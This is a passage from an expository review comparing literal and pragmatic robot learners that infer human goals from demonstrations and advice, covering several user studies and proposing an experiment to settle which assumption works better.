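| Teaching | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Teaching | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

*Expected joint score with people who make no errors, calculated from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's rewards. The average assumes that one person in five wants the squat shape.*

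The averages follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, and with literal people the pragmatic robot loses 0.4. But the middle columns support the reply. The squat shape is out of reach with the literal robot, while with the pragmatic robot either shape is available to anyone who makes the right move. (The pragmatic robot always puts its own block at the side, so its move doesn't depend on the person's. The person controls the outcome because the robot leaves the choice of shape to them.)

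This control is most valuable when the robot's prior is wrong. Suppose half of people want the squat shape, but the robot still assumes one in five do. With literal people, the literal robot now averages 1 and the pragmatic robot 1.5. The theorem excludes this case because a robot with a wrong prior isn't responding as well as possible.

The reply overstates this advantage by claiming it holds regardless of how accurate the model is. A literal person who wants the tall shape gets the wrong one half the time from the pragmatic robot, but always gets the right one from the literal robot. They could avoid this by putting their block on top, but they would have to know that the pragmatic robot interprets a block at the side as a request for the squat shape. In a longer task, the pragmatic robot's confidence could also make it harder to correct. At a β of 10, after a block is placed at the side,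 the pragmatic robot gives the squat shape a probability of 0.95, while the literal robot gives it only 0.33. Someone who wanted the tall shape would therefore need to provide evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of nearly 40 to bring the pragmatic robot to the literal robot's belief.

Whether people gain control in practice depends on whether they discover how the robot interprets their moves. A calculation without human participants can't show whether they do.

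### When people can see what the learner understood

People do seem to discover this when they get feedback. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) had 48 people describe patterns of coloured animals on a 7 × 7 grid to two robots by revealing one square at a time. After each square, the robot displayed its best guess. The literal robot treated all patterns that fitted the revealed squares as equally likely. Among these, the pragmatic robot favoured patterns for which those squares would have been a good choice to reveal.

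People needed 2.8 fewer squares on average with the pragmatic robot, and 77 per cent found it easier to work with. Some said it could work out a pattern's size from its corners, while the literal robot also needed them to mark the empty space outside. People did about as well as an ideal simulated teacher when working with the pragmatic robot, but significantly worse than that teacher when working with the literal one. Pu and colleagues take the worse result as a sign that people naturally expect a listener to be pragmatic.

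These people were describing patterns, not demonstrating what they valued, and all of them were trying to communicate. The study therefore shows that G can be large but provides no evidence about L. Unlike these people, Milli and Dragan's demonstrators never saw how a learner had interpreted their moves and so could not adjust, which could explain why that test had the opposite result.

Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu (2022), in *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications*, found some evidence that this matters. They replayed the squares people had chosen for the pragmatic robot to a faster, approximate version of it. The two versions did equally well with simulated teachers, but the new one did worse with the recorded human choices. Vaduguru and colleagues suspect an "interaction gap", because people could adapt to the original robot but not to its replacement. The pattern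 wasn't consistent, however, as an approximate *literal* robot did better on recorded choices than the literal robot people had interacted with.

Practice could also help people teach a literal learner. Someone who sees the robot cross a forbidden lawn can look for a clearer way to warn it. Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler robots that people find easier to teach, so a live test would not necessarily favour the pragmatic learner.

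### Learners that infer whether someone is teaching

A learner doesn't have to choose between the two assumptions in advance. Suppose the robot has watched someone cross three lawns where it already knew the grass was fine. A literal person would cross all three with probability 1/8 and a teacher with probability 1, so even odds become 8 to 1 in favour of teaching. If the same person then takes the pavement beside an unfamiliar lawn, the probability that its grass is fine drops to about 0.05. If they had taken the pavement beside any of the three known lawns, the robot would have known they were not teaching, and that probability would be one third.

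Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, built a learner of this kind and ran it on the demonstrations with coloured tiles. It inferred the safe colours and the person's intention together. On average, it rated an intention to inform as more probable when the person had been asked to show, so the path carries some information about whether someone is teaching.

The same paper tested how much the assumption matters to human observers. Each person watched one demonstration and judged which colours were safe. Some were told that the demonstrator was communicating, and the others were not. Watching a demonstrator who had been asked to show multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.5. Being told that the demonstrator was communicating mattered much less, multiplying the odds by only 1.14.

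Observers who watched someone just play showed no sign of being harmed by believing that the person was teaching, the mismatch that Milli and Dragan rank last. However, the estimate was imprecise, and observers who were told nothing may have assumed that they were being taught anyway. The information also raised observers' confidence about as much as a real teaching demonstration did, though it affected accuracy much less, which is a mild form of the pragmatic learner's mistake on the lawn.

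The most direct response to Milli and Dragan uses language instead of demonstrations. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked people to advise tourists picking mushrooms. An adviser could name a mushroom to pick or describe the value of a feature, such as spots. Some tourists would visit only the patch the adviser could see, and others would go on to one or three unknown patches. Advisers mostly named a mushroom when the tourist would visit only one patch, and mostly described a feature when the tourist would visit more.

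A pragmatic listener can use this to judge how widely the advice applies, but it needs to know how far ahead the adviser was thinking. The researchers compared several listeners on 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 people:

| Listener | Average reward at future patches |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, with a fixed assumption about how far ahead advisers think | 0.83 and 0.91 |
| Pragmatic, given the true number of patches | 0.93 |
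| Pragmatic, inferring how far ahead each adviser was thinking | 0.94 |

*Results from Sumers and colleagues, who tried two fixed assumptions. A listener that knew the value of every feature would average 1.75.*

The listener that inferred the adviser's outlook did slightly but significantly better than the one that knew the number of patches, apparently because people didn't follow the theory exactly. Both fixed assumptions also beat literal listening, even though each was wrong for many advisers. But in simulations reported in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), a pragmatic listener that assumed too long an outlook read too much into the advice and did worse than a literal one. Inferring the outlook removed this risk.

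These results are encouraging for learners that stay uncertain about the person. But every adviser was trying to help, so the listeners only had to work out how someone was teaching, not whether they were teaching at all. Milli and Dragan's failed repair shows that allowing for a mixture of two behaviors isn't enough if people depart from both.

Teachers' ordinary mistakes are one such departure. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked 39 people to teach text patterns, such as "any five digits", by giving examples that did or didn't match. A pragmatic learner generally identified the patterns better than a literal one, though there were only three candidates to choose from each time. People mislabelled 6.6 per cent of their examples, and Ouyang and Frank warn that such errors could be especially damaging to a learner that expects its teacher to be helpful. Allowing for noise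 may reduce the damage. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) reports that its teacher-aware method worked with human teachers, especially when it assumed they were only noisily rational.

### What would decide the matter

None of these studies measures all three quantities that matter: the share of people who teach, the gain from treating them as teachers, and the loss from treating everyone else that way. An experiment could measure them by having people pursue assigned goals in front of a robot that will later act for them somewhere new. One group would have a reason to teach the robot, and another would not know it was learning. A third group would know it was learning but receive no instructions, which is probably how most people would meet such a robot. This third group's behaviour would give an estimate of q.

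Each group would work with a literal learner, a pragmatic learner and one that infers whether the person is teaching. People would see what the robot did after each demonstration and then give another. The researchers would also replay each person's demonstrations to the learners that person had not worked with, to separate the effect of the learner's assumption from the effect of people adapting to it. They would record the average reward and how often someone had a goal that none of their demonstrations could get the robot to pursue, which is the failure Lazarski and Fernández Fisac want to prevent.

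If the pragmatic learner still gains nothing from willing teachers who have practiced, Milli and Dragan's advice to interpret people literally should stand. If it gains a lot, the choice depends on q and on how much it loses with people who aren't teaching. If the learner that infers people's intentions does about as well as the better of the other two in every group, designers won't need to choose between them.
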